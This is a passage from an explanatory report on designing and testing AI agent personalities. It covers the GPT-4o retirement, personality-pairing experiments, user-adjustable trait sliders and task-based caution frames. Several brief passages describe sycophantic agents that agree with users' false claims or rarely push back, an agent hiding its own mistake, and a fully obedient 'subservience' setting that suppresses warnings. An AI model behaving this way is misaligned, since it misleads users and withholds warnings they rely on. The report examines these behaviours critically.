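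Average scores also didn't show differences within conversations. In the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis was as low as 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A team comparing models should look separately at the moments where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the message just before a payment.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Keeman and Keeman ran their comparison because of the best-known case of users objecting to a change of model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers needed more time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's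 conversational style and warmth.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said it did this because newer models now had better personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to recreate it.

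The #Keep4o protesters had practical objections as well as affection for the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of personal attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other posts came from people who had built their work around the model's habits. One called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Many paying customers also objected to losing the right to choose a model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorted a much larger collection of posts by theme, also found complaints about notice periods and about whether the replacements were ready. Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post, so neither can show how typical those people were.

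Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. They tested models through the programming interface, which may not behave like the versions in ChatGPT, and chose the smallest model of the new generation. They also told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in default warmth. EmpathyC, an automated assessment tool, gave all three models almost 9 out of 10 for empathy, leaving little room to detect an improvement. Users may also have lost something the tool did not measure, such as humour or rhythm. Asking users to compare the models without knowing which was which would be a better test of what they had lost.

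The case gives teams that run agents a reason to plan for a model's withdrawal. Models can be withdrawn quickly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists the GPT-5.1 models as retired from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. The team should set the agent to use an exact model version where the supplier allows it, keep the old version available alongside the new one for a while, and tell users what will change. If the new workshop agent asks for confirmation more often, users who know this in advance are less likely to think it is a fault.

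### Who owns the specification

One named person who answers for the agent's work, such as the head of events for the workshop agent, should decide whether a changed trait is an improvement, a fault or an acceptable drawback. If the engineers who write the prompts decide alone, they may remove a rule to shorten a prompt without knowing why it was there. If the marketing department decides, the agent may become friendlier but less willing to report problems.

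Anyone should be able to propose a change, but the owner should approve it only after seeing the test results. A second person, responsible for safety or finance, should also approve changes that affect payments, personal data or vulnerable users. For each version of the specification, the team should record the model, the prompt, any steering or training, the test results and the reason for the change. If users complain in March that the agent has become abrupt, the team can see what changed in February and restore the earlier version.

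The team's specification adds to the model developer's own. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are both public, so a team can test a model against them. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution likewise explains the intended character instead of only listing principles.

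Broad values, like trait words, cover more situations than rules but are harder to test. To check either document, a tester has to turn a general statement into a prediction. For example, a tester can reasonably predict from "honesty" that the workshop agent will admit that it booked the wrong room even if the user hasn't noticed. If the agent hides the mistake, its behaviour doesn't match the document, but the cause could be the developer's training or the team's own prompt. Running the same task without the team's prompt helps to separate the two.

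Public documents are also too general to settle how soon or how warmly an agent should mention an overfull room. Reani and colleagues argue that developers should distinguish safety limits, which customers cannot change, from style defaults, which customers should be able to change and keep changed. Until developers do this, a team's agent may return to the developer's preferred warmth however carefully the team writes the specification. The owner then has to switch models, build in the trait another way, or relax the specification.

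## Matching the agent's personality to the user

Once a team has a stable trait profile for its agent, it can give every user the same profile or try personality pairing, which means choosing the agent's profile based on the user's measured traits. A talkative organiser might get a talkative workshop agent, or a quiet one that leaves more room to talk. Psychological theories support each choice, but until recently hardly anyone had tested whether either leads to better work.

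### Similarity and complementary fit

Similarity-attraction is the hypothesis that people prefer partners who resemble them. The psychologist Donn Byrne developed it in the 1960s from research on shared attitudes, and later studies extended it to personality. The competing hypothesis, complementary fit, is that people do better with a partner who supplies what they lack, as when one person likes to take charge and the other is happy to follow. In the interpersonal circumplex, a model with axes for warmth and dominance, people tend to respond to warmth with warmth but to dominance with submission, so a good partner would be similar in warmth and opposite in dominance.

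The classic evidence that people prefer machines with personalities like their own (similarity-attraction) is now mainly of historical interest. In experiments published in 2000 and 2001, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee played people computer voices designed to sound introverted or extraverted. Participants preferred the voice that matched their own personality, even when personality was irrelevant to what the voice said. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results since then. Drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs, but matching a virtual human's voice to the listener's extraversion had no such effect when it gave mental health advice.

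These studies mostly measured what people liked or trusted. Two colleagues who enjoy each other's company may also miss the same mistakes, so a preference for similar partners does not show that similar partners do better work.

### The advertising experiment

The largest test of pairing measured the work that people and agents produced together. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026), Ju and Aral paired 1,258 people in the United States with AI agents to make online advertisements for a think tank's year-end report.

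Each participant first answered a ten-question Big Five survey. Ju and Aral then randomly set each of the agent's five traits to high or low, using P² descriptions in its prompt. This produced 32 possible profiles, with about 39 people for each. The person and the agent shared a workspace for 40 minutes. Every ten seconds, the agent could send a message, edit the text, choose an image, generate a new one or wait. Only the person could submit an advertisement, and the pairs submitted 7,266 in total.

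A separate group of 1,198 people rated the advertisements from 1 to 7 on text quality, image appeal and how likely they would be to click. Each advertisement received at least three sets of ratings. Ju and Aral also ran 2,000 advertisements on the social media platform X in January and February 2025. They divided these into 400 campaigns, each comparing five advertisements in its own set of postal areas. Users saw the advertisements nearly 5 million times.

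Fewer than 2,000 of the advertisements on X provide evidence about pairing, because some came from all-human teams in another part of the experiment. *Collaborating with AI Agents*, a United Nations University summary of an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that advertisements from all-human and human–AI teams performed about equally well on X.

### What one coefficient means

Ju and Aral estimated the effects of all the traits together:

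predicted quality = effects of the person's 5 traits + effects of the agent's 5 traits + effects of 25 pairings

There are 25 pairings because each of the person's five traits can combine with each of the agent's five. The term for one pairing is

b × H × A

Here H is the person's score on a trait, from 0 for the lowest possible to 1 for the highest. A is 1 if the agent's trait is high and 0 if it is low. The coefficient b is how much the effect of the agent's trait changes from people at the bottom of the scale to people at the top.

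Suppose that, for the least extraverted people, a highly conscientious agent raises predicted quality by 0.2 compared with an agent low in conscientiousness. If b for extraverted people and conscientious agents is −0.5, the effect for a person with extraversion H is 0.2 − 0.5H.

| Person's extraversion (H) | Effect of a highly conscientious agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.3 |

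A negative b therefore doesn't mean that a pairing produces bad work. If the conscientious agent had started with an advantage of 0.8, it would still have been the better choice for the most extraverted people, by 0.3. Ju and Aral write that one pairing produced the lowest-quality advertisements, but the pairing's coefficient alone can't support that claim.

The units are also less intuitive than points on the rating scale, because Ju and Aral used an ordered logit model, which predicts the odds of a higher rating. A rise of 0.5 in predicted quality multiplies those odds by about 1.65.

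Ju and Aral set the agents' traits at random, so they can attribute differences between agents high and low in a trait to the prompts. They couldn't assign people's personalities, so an apparent effect of a person's extraversion might come from something that tends to go with it, such as age. No participant worked with an agent in its default manner, so the results only compare high with low levels of a trait. A team whose agent has an ordinary, moderate manner cannot tell from them whether changing it would help.

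### Which pairings mattered

With 25 pairings to test, at least one would probably look significant by chance even if none had any effect. Ju and Aral therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. The three largest effects on overall quality were all negative.

| Person | Agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | Below 0.001 |
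| Conscientious | Agreeable | 0.01 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | 0.049 |

The last of these only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The figure of 7,266 advertisements also overstates the evidence. Each person made almost six on average with the same agent, so the number of people matters more than the number of advertisements.

Some pairings improved one part of the advertisement. Extraverted people produced better text with extraverted agents, as did open people with conscientious agents. Conscientious people did better work with either conscientious or open agents. But agreeable people produced worse text with extraverted agents and worse images with open agents.

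Neither theory explains this pattern well. Similarity-attraction applies only to people and agents with the same trait, which covers 5 of the 25 pairings and none of the three largest effects. It fits the finding that extraverted and conscientious people benefited from similar agents, but it doesn't explain why conscientious agents suit open people and not extraverted ones.

Some of the improvement may not require matching agents to users. Across all participants, extraverted agents led to better text and conscientious agents led to worse text, so a team making advertisements could give everyone a more extraverted agent without measuring anyone's personality.

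In the field test, users clicked more often on advertisements made by neurotic people paired with neurotic agents, even after Ju and Aral accounted for rated quality. Either these advertisements had some appeal that the raters missed, or the result is a coincidence.

Ju and Aral found much less evidence that pairings affected teamwork. Participants answered 35 questions about communication, coordination, balance of contributions, mutual support, effort and cohesion. No single pairing had a significant effect after correction. As a group, the 25 pairings were significantly related to the social side of teamwork (p = 0.022), but not to the task side. Some pairings may therefore affect how it feels to work together, but the results don't show which ones.

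### Did the agents push back too little?

Ju and Aral suggest that the worst pairings combined determined people with compliant agents. For example, an extraverted person enthusiastically proposes a plan, and a conscientious agent carries it out efficiently without asking whether it is a good one. They explored this by having a language model label the chat messages, then comparing agents high and low in the relevant trait.

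| Pairing | Behaviour of the agent | High-trait agent | Low-trait agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted person, conscientious agent | Questioning | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Conscientious person, agreeable agent | Pushing back | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Neurotic person, conscientious agent | Pushing back | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The differences are in the expected direction but tiny. In the last two pairings, the agent pushed back about one time fewer in every thousand messages, which seems too small a change to noticeably worsen an advertisement made in a few minutes. The explanation also fits badly with the finding that conscientious people did better with conscientious agents. Conscientious people are determined too, so they should have done worse with an agent that simply carried out their plans.

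Ju and Aral conclude that sycophantic AI is likely to reduce the quality of joint work. That may be true, but almost none of their agents challenged anyone, so their experiment could hardly test it. A better test would set the amount of disagreement directly, as Yan and colleagues did with their contrarian agents, and measure whether extraverted people benefit most.

### From quality to clicks

Advertisers care about clicks more than ratings. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), a press release from the business school where Aral works, reports that better text raised the click-through rate on X by about 7% and lowered the cost of each click by about 30 cents. Ju and Aral combine this with the size of the pairing effect. If a favourable pairing improves quality by 0.39 standard deviations, and an improvement of one standard deviation brings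 7.0% more clicks, then

0.39 × 7.0% ≈ 2.7% more clicks

A campaign that would have had 10,000 clicks would get about 270 more. This figure comes from multiplying two estimates, not from directly comparing well-paired and badly paired teams, and it depends on several assumptions.

- **Quality causes the clicks.** Ju and Aral did not assign text quality at random. Advertisements with better text may also have had a more appealing subject.
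- **All improvements in quality are equally valuable.** The 7.0% comes from differences among all the advertisements in the test. Improvements due to pairing may affect clicks differently, for example by making the grammar tidier but the headline no more interesting.
- **The relationship is a straight line.** An improvement of 0.39 standard deviations has to bring 39% of the benefit of a full one, whether the advertisement started out poor or excellent.
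- **Nothing else changes.** A pairing that improves the text may worsen the image. It may also affect clicks without affecting quality, as the result for neurotic people and neurotic agents suggests.
- **Both estimates are accurate.** If the true figures were 0.2 standard deviations and 4%, the gain would be only 0.8%.

An advertiser could test the prediction directly by comparing paired and unpaired teams, but would need a lot of data. A standard approximation for the number of clicks needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, is

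2 × (2.8 ÷ relative difference)²

For a difference of 2.7%, this comes to about 21,500 clicks per group. If 1% of viewers click, each group's advertisements would need to appear more than 2 million times.

### How well the result might carry over

The main reason for caution is that the prompts barely changed the agents. In Ju and Aral's manipulation checks, agents prompted to be high in a trait differed from those prompted to be low in it by a Cohen's d of 0.12 to 0.17, below the conventional threshold for a small effect. With a d of 0.15, an agent prompted to be high would show more of the trait than one prompted to be low about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

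A difference of 0.39 standard deviations in quality is surprisingly large for such small differences in behaviour. The checks may have missed part of what the prompts changed. The pairing effects may also be overestimates, because the largest of 25 uncertain estimates is usually larger than the true effect. A second experiment testing only the three largest effects would show how large they are when measured again.

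All the agents ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. A current agent might write good text whatever its user's personality, leaving less for pairing to improve. It might also follow a trait description more closely, which could make the effects larger.

Participants also didn't know they were working with an AI until the survey afterwards. They had waited a few seconds in a simulated queue, as if for another person. Some may have taken an odd reply as rudeness or laziness in a human colleague. People who know they are using an agent may react less strongly to its manner, and teams that follow good practice on disclosure will tell their users that it is an AI.

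Ju and Aral acknowledge that the pairing effects were not fully predictable, and that results from a 40-minute marketing task may not apply to work such as programming. They assigned profiles at random and looked afterwards for combinations that did well or badly. Nobody has yet used their findings to choose agents for a new group of people and checked whether the work improved.

### What the publicity claimed

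*What is personality pairing?*, an earlier summary from the same business school, MIT Sloan, is more favourable. It describes an early version of the research and reports that pairing can "greatly enhance collaboration". The table compares its claims with the later findings.

| Outcome | MIT Sloan's earlier summary | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Conscientious agents improved the performance of conscientious people | Supported for parts of the advertisement, but not among the three largest effects on overall quality |
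| Productivity | Conscientious agents made extraverted people more productive | The same pairing had the largest negative effect on quality |
| Teamwork | Conscientious agents improved teamwork with conscientious people | No single pairing had a significant effect after correction |

A manager who relied on the summary might give extraverted staff conscientious agents and get more advertisements, but of lower quality. Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say*, a report on the early paper, had already mentioned that extraverted people produced worse images and text with conscientious agents.

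The productivity results also changed between versions. In a later draft, Ju and Aral reported that agreeable agents, not conscientious ones, helped extraverted people submit more advertisements. They also found trade-offs between quantity and quality. Agreeable people made more advertisements but with worse images when paired with open agents, and fewer advertisements but with better text when paired with neurotic agents. A claim that pairing improves "performance" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether that means more work or better work.

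The 2026 press release is closer to the published study and lists bad pairings as well as good ones. But its introduction promises "the most effective ways businesses can use and benefit from AI personalization", and a single advertising task cannot establish what those are.

Ju and Aral also have a financial interest in the result, which they declare in the paper. They co-founded Pairium AI, a company developing technology to personalise AI for people who work with it. They registered their main analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose results that suited the company. But their analysis of how agents pushed back was exploratory, and a replication by researchers with no stake in pairing would be more persuasive.

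### Shared opinions and matched personalities

A large experiment on conversation found little benefit from matching. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a controversial question with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The questions included whether the rich should pay more tax and whether space exploration is worth the money. They first measured each participant's extraversion and opinion, then prompted the model to be either introverted or extraverted and to argue either for or against the proposal.

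People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion. Matching its extraversion to theirs slightly reduced trust on balance. The table shows the trust (from 1 to 5) that the published regression coefficients predict for people one point above or below the midpoint of each scale.

| Participant | Trust in a matching model | Trust in the opposite model |
|---|---|---|
| Against the proposal | 3.67 | 3.08 |
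| For the proposal | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Introverted | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| Extraverted | 3.39 | 3.56 |

Eder and colleagues calculated standardised coefficients to compare the two kinds of matching directly. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations a rating changes when the match improves by one standard deviation.

| Rating | Shared opinion | Matched extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.218 | −0.069 |
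| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Satisfaction | 0.156 | −0.045 |

Even the effects of shared opinion are modest. The model's position and the participant's opinion together explained about 5% of the variation in trust, while personality explained about 1%.

A weak prompt probably does not explain why matching personalities had no benefit. Another model correctly identified the assigned personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations, although Eder and colleagues did not check whether participants noticed it. The prompt for extraversion also changed how the model described itself on the other four Big Five traits, so participants may have been responding to more than extraversion.

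Introverted people gave the introverted model lower ratings, while the extraverted model did about equally well with everyone. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a model that was also reserved, which would support complementary fit. They also suggest that people may be used to extraverted assistants. If so, the preference could change as people use agents with other personalities.

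People found the model more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more after talking to it when it disagreed. Some of this difference would appear without any persuasion, because people who disagree with the model have further to move and extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people are asked again. Even so, ratings of persuasiveness were a poor guide to what changed people's minds.

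An agent matched to its user's personality may succeed by agreeing with the user. If an organiser wrongly believes that 80 people will fit in a room, an agent that agrees may seem more trustworthy and competent than one that gives the correct figure. A company that judges pairings by user satisfaction could therefore mistake sycophancy for a good personality match.

The experiment undermines the simplest form of pairing, in which quiet people get quiet agents. It does not contradict Ju and Aral's experiment, because it varied only extraversion and measured impressions of a short debate, while theirs measured finished work.

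### Evidence from voices

Two studies from the Georgia Institute of Technology revisited Nass and Lee's question with more realistic voices. The researchers gave personality tests to people who had recorded their voices. From those with usable recordings, they chose the most introverted and most extraverted man and woman, then used AI to generate a voice from each. All four voices read the same passage about job burnout.

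In the first study, Hackney and colleagues asked 388 students to rate how extraverted the voices sounded. The students could tell the two female voices apart but not the two male ones. One male voice had a noticeable Southern accent, which may have affected how they heard it. Students also tended to hear the first voice as similar to themselves, but the correlation was only 0.12 and not significant after correction.

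The second study, *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), asked 146 students how much they liked the voices. Similarity-attraction predicts that extraverted students will like extraverted voices more than introverted students do, but the correlation between students' extraversion and their liking for those voices was −0.02, effectively zero. For the introverted voices it was 0.28, so more extraverted students tended to like them more.

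This result matches what Eder and colleagues found in text and is the opposite of what Nass and Lee reported. It is still weak evidence, because the researchers had not planned the comparison, it involved only 68 students, and each type of voice came from a single speaker. The students listened to a five-minute monologue, so the idea that introverts struggle to keep a conversation going cannot explain the result.

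The researchers suggest that an agent's personality may need to fit the topic more than the user. This is plausible, but they used only one passage, so they could not test it.

People's personalities may also affect which model they prefer. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 32 people work with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on tasks such as data analysis and creative writing, and found that preferences differed between four personality types. Each type had only eight people, so these differences are uncertain. Because the two models differ in skill as well as manner, the study also cannot show which difference influenced people's preferences.

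### What to measure before offering pairing

Matching an agent's personality to the user is only worthwhile if different users need different agents. Suppose a team tests a brisk and a chatty version of the workshop agent and counts how many of 100 planted problems each user-agent pair fixes.

| Users | Brisk agent | Chatty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 70 | 76 |
| Extraverted | 78 | 74 |

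If half the users are introverted, the average is 75 problems when everyone gets the chatty agent, 74 when everyone gets the brisk agent, and 77 when each user gets the agent that suits them. Pairing therefore raises the average by 2 problems over the best single profile. The 5-problem difference between right and wrong pairings overstates the benefit.

That benefit also depends on classifying users correctly. If the team gives a share e of each group the wrong agent, the benefit falls to

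2 − 5e

With 20% of users misclassified, pairing improves results by only 1 problem in 100. At 40% the benefit disappears, and beyond that pairing does harm. Misclassification is a serious risk with a ten-question survey, which has just two questions for each trait. The team can ask some users to retake the survey a few weeks later and see how many would get a different agent. If many would, the team should use a longer survey or give everyone the same profile.

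The team should first run a manipulation check to confirm that the profiles behave differently enough to be worth comparing. It can then randomly assign users to the existing agent or one of the new profiles and compare their finished work. The team should measure quality, speed and users' experience separately, because a pairing can improve one and worsen another. It should also count how often each profile accepts a user's false claim, since the team may otherwise choose an agent that people like because it agrees with them.

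The team should retest any promising pairing with new users, because the best result from many comparisons often shrinks when retested. The second test should compare three groups: users with the existing agent, users with the best single profile, and users with a profile matched to their traits. Collecting data on users' personalities brings privacy obligations, so it is justified only if matched profiles do better than the best single profile.

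Some traits should stay the same for every user. Extraverted people may make better advertisements with a less conscientious agent, but an extraverted organiser booking a workshop still needs the agent to check the size of the room before it pays the deposit. A team can safely vary how much the agent chats or how many options it offers, while keeping its checks and warnings the same for everyone.

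## Letting the personality adapt

A workshop organiser may want a talkative agent while she is choosing a theme and a terse one on the morning of the event. A fixed profile that averages these preferences will be wrong both times. An agent can adapt when the user changes a setting, when the task triggers a rule, or when the system infers what the user wants.

| What sets the traits | Example | What should stay fixed | Who can see the change | Who can reverse it |
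|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The organiser picks "brief" from a menu | Checks, warnings and anything else without a setting | The user, who made it | The user, at once |
| The task | The agent starts asking for confirmation when a payment is due | The underlying profile, and the rule that links the task to the behaviour | The team that wrote the rule, and users if the agent tells them | The team, unless it gives users an override |
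| Inference | The agent shortens its messages after the organiser skips several | Whatever the team has explicitly protected | Possibly nobody, unless the system keeps a readable record | The user, but only if she can find and correct the record |

### Giving users the controls

The most thorough study of user control is by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, who built a chatbot on GPT-4.1 with a five-level slider for each of the eight dimensions first proposed for GPT-3. Sixty people aged 19 to 58, recruited online, each had three conversations of six exchanges, in random order. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could move one after each exchange.

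The conversations were meant to call for different kinds of support. In the "informational" one, participants talked through a looming deadline. In the "emotional" one, they discussed a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and in the "appraisal" one, how to lead a team with one idle member and another with strong, conflicting ideas. The categories overlap, since the deadline scenario also described someone who was anxious and sleeping badly.

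People wanted some of the same things across conversations. After each one, they ticked the traits they had found noticeable or relevant. Between 39 and 43 of the 60 people ticked engagement (curiosity and responsiveness). Decency (politeness and respect) got 28 to 35 ticks, and serviceability (practical helpfulness) got 23 to 36. Hardly anyone ticked instability or neuroticism.

Other preferences depended on the conversation. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues grouped participants first by their slider settings, then by how they had moved the sliders. "Steady" users made few changes, "adaptive" users experimented and often raised traits over time, and "reactive" users moved traits up and down in response to what the chatbot did.

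| Conversation | High traits in the largest final group | Share in that group | Commonest way of adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness | 47% | Adaptive (63%) |
| Emotional | Serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency | 58% | Reactive (63%) |
| Appraisal | Serviceability, decency | 58% | Steady (48%) |

Another 38% of people in the informational conversation ended with a plain assistant that was high only in serviceability, so no single setting suited nearly everyone, even for one task.

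The findings on patterns of adjustment are less certain. The paper's results section describes most users in the informational conversation as adaptive, but its discussion section describes them as steady. Users could also change only one slider per exchange, so someone who knew exactly which three traits to correct needed three exchanges and might look like an experimenter.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues also conclude that people gradually came to treat the chatbot as more of a partner. This conclusion rests partly on the group names, which ChatGPT suggested and the researchers checked. In the emotional conversation, the largest group was called "Supportive Engager" at the start and "Highly Capable Supportive Partner" at the end, although the same four traits were high both times.

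They recommend guaranteeing engagement, decency and serviceability by default, and leaving neuroticism, instability and subservience adjustable because people moved those most. The defaults are sensible, but large adjustments don't show that a trait should stay adjustable. People may have moved it a lot only to get rid of it, in which case a fixed low level would serve them better. Leaving subservience adjustable is even riskier, because the chatbot's instructions at level 5 were to be fully obedient and always agree. An organiser who chose that level for the workshop agent would switch off the warning about the room, perhaps thinking she had only made it more polite.

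Sliders were also hard to use. Fifteen people reported that moving them had little effect, and one found it hard to imagine how all eight would combine. Seven asked for ready-made personalities to start from. The chatbot's hidden instructions also caused some of the frustration, because they made it hold back its full answer until the last exchange, whatever the slider settings. One participant complained about how long the answer took.

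### Why the rise in trust proves little

Participants' average trust rose from 3.57 out of 5 before the study to 3.85 after it. The rise of 0.28 is statistically significant, with a 95% range from 0.15 to 0.40. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues attribute it to good experiences with the chatbot and its human-like qualities. Crediting the sliders would go further than that explanation.

But the first questionnaire was about AI systems in general, and the second was about this chatbot. Someone could give AI systems in general 3.57 and this chatbot 3.85 without having changed their mind.

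The study also had no group that used a chatbot with a fixed personality. Without one, the rise could come from the sliders, from GPT-4.1's ordinary manner, or from an hour of pleasant conversation in which nothing was at stake. A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups:

- one group with sliders
- one with the chatbot's default personality
- one with a fixed personality copied from someone in the slider group.

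If the slider group trusted the chatbot more than the group with copied settings did, that would show that having control increases trust. If people with copied settings trusted it more than people with the default did, that would show that the settings increase trust regardless of who chose them. The chatbot should also give some wrong answers, to test whether any extra trust is warranted.

### What ChatGPT lets people change

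ChatGPT offers the ready-made personalities that participants asked for. Its menu has a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky in late 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. An eighth option, Nerdy, is no longer available, as haverin explains in *OpenAI's Goblins*, a personal newsletter.

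Since December 2025, users have also been able to set four characteristics (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji) to "more", "default" or "less". A new personality applies to every chat, including existing ones, while OpenAI says a characteristic affects the current chat and new ones. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* explains that custom instructions, where users describe themselves and how they want ChatGPT to reply, apply to new conversations until the user changes or removes them.

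According to OpenAI, a personality changes neither ChatGPT's abilities nor its safety rules. The company's own examples show how hard it is to change the manner of an answer without changing its content. Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the default personality answers "technically… maybe", and Candid answers "not really". OpenAI also lists clear warnings about risks and gaps as a feature of Candid, which raises the question of how reliably the other personalities give them.

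The examples for warmth also differ in substance. When a user asks for tips on preparing for a job interview, the less warm reply recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer one opens with encouragement and leaves out both tips. These are short illustrations, not test results, but a team that offers a warmth setting should check that the warm version of its workshop agent still mentions the room.

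The personality users select in the menu may also differ from the one they get. If ChatGPT has saved a memory that someone prefers serious replies, that memory can weaken or override the Quirky personality they chose later. A user who has forgotten the memory might think the setting is broken. An agent that combines several sources of instructions should be able to tell the user which one took priority, as in "I'm keeping this formal because you asked me to in March."

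### Letting the task decide

People keep the same personality even though they behave differently at a funeral and a party. *PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) is designed to give language models the same combination of stability and flexibility. It combines a lasting profile with a library of frames for eight settings: work, family, friendship, strangers, solitude, romance, learning and public speaking. The profile sets a level for each Big Five trait and includes an invented life history covering education, experience, family circumstances and culture.

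Each frame describes people's roles in a setting, who holds power, which norms apply and what is at stake. A work frame might specify that an employee is reporting to a manager, should keep client details confidential and could damage the project by hiding a delay. The prompt combines the lasting profile with the frame for the current scene, so a reserved character can be brief with a stranger and more open with a friend.

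Meng and Chen used this structure to generate 38,880 fictional records, and trained small models on them with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. To test the profile, they had each model answer a 120-item Big Five questionnaire in character and calculated

profile accuracy = 100 − average gap between target and measured percentile

For example, if the target for extraversion is the 80th percentile and the answers put the character at the 60th, the gap for that trait is 20.

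Profile accuracy rose from 50.12 to 61.81 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 71.25 to 72.18 for one with 3 billion. The targets were spread evenly over 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so a profile at the 50th percentile on every trait would be off by 30 points on average and score 70. The larger model scored only slightly above this baseline, and the smaller one scored below it.

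The results of removing parts of the system are also hard to interpret. The larger model's score fell to 68.37 without the work frame and to 62.32 without the romance frame. Meng and Chen take such drops as a sign that every part matters. But with any one part missing, the model scored lower than the 71.25 it scored without PsyAgent. It may simply have come to depend on the full prompt it was trained on.

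Human ratings are better evidence. Meng and Chen generated conversations for 30 characters, with and without PsyAgent, from three scripts: a work disagreement before a deadline, a conflict between friends or partners, and reflection after a setback. Three people rated each conversation from 1 to 7 without knowing whether PsyAgent had been used.

| Quality | Original description | PsyAgent |
|---|---|---|
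| Fits the situation | 4.43 | 5.13 |
| Stays in character | 4.07 | 4.91 |
| Shows the right traits | 4.23 | 4.84 |
| Sounds natural | 4.52 | 4.81 |

So a character can fit the situation better without becoming less consistent. But the experiment doesn't show that the frames were responsible, because PsyAgent also supplied a much fuller description of the character and used a trained model. Testing a version with the lasting profile but no frames would have separated these effects. On PersonaGym, an automated benchmark with 200 characters, the gains were small. The largest raised a model's overall score from 3.13 to 3.21. Control of toxic language improved in some models and worsened in others.

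A working agent can borrow the two-part structure and leave out the life history. It needs a short profile that never changes and a few frames for the stages of its work.

### A coding agent on two kinds of system

Garg and colleagues also advise making an agent more cautious as the stakes rise. Suppose a team uses one agent to build a prototype of a payment page and later to maintain the live version, where customers spend real money. The team could write two frames, one for each stage.

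| Behaviour | Prototype | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the part it changed | Runs every test, then tries the change on a copy of the live system |
| Gaps in the request | Chooses an option and notes it | Asks the developer |
| Size of a change | May rewrite a whole file | Makes the smallest change that works and prepares a way to undo it |
| Doubts | Carries on and lists them at the end | Stops and reports them at once |
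| Honesty | Reports every failed or skipped test, never claims a check it didn't run, and admits its own mistakes | The same |

The agent may skip tests on the prototype as long as it tells the developer which ones it skipped. When the prototype goes live, the developer can use that list to see what still needs doing.

An agent can make most of the change in caution without changing its personality. The cost rule for warnings also works for confirmations if the cost of asking replaces the cost of a false alarm. If asking costs £5 of the developer's time and a fault in the prototype costs £45 to fix, the agent should ask when the probability of a fault is above 5 ÷ (5 + 45), or 10%. If a fault in the live system would cost £4,995, the threshold is 0.1%. An agent that sees a 2% chance of a fault therefore goes ahead on the prototype but asks on the live system. Because it applies the same rule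 in both places, a tester can predict what it will do.

The team also has to decide what switches the frame. If the agent relies on what the developer tells it, a tired developer can write "this is only a prototype" and get a careless agent on the live system. It is safer for software to choose the frame based on which system the agent has permission to change. The software can switch to the cautious frame automatically, but a person should approve the switch back. The agent should announce either switch in a sentence, so that the developer doesn't mistake a sudden run of questions for a fault.

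### Guessing what the user wants

Using menus takes effort, and most people leave most settings alone. An agent that worked out each user's preferences would spare them the trouble, and companies are moving in that direction. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, partly to improve personalisation. In December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced wider access to dots, assistants that "learn what matters to you" and offer help before the user asks. In one example, which is close to the workshop agent's job, a dot notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. Dots are on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, so some employees will have one without choosing it.

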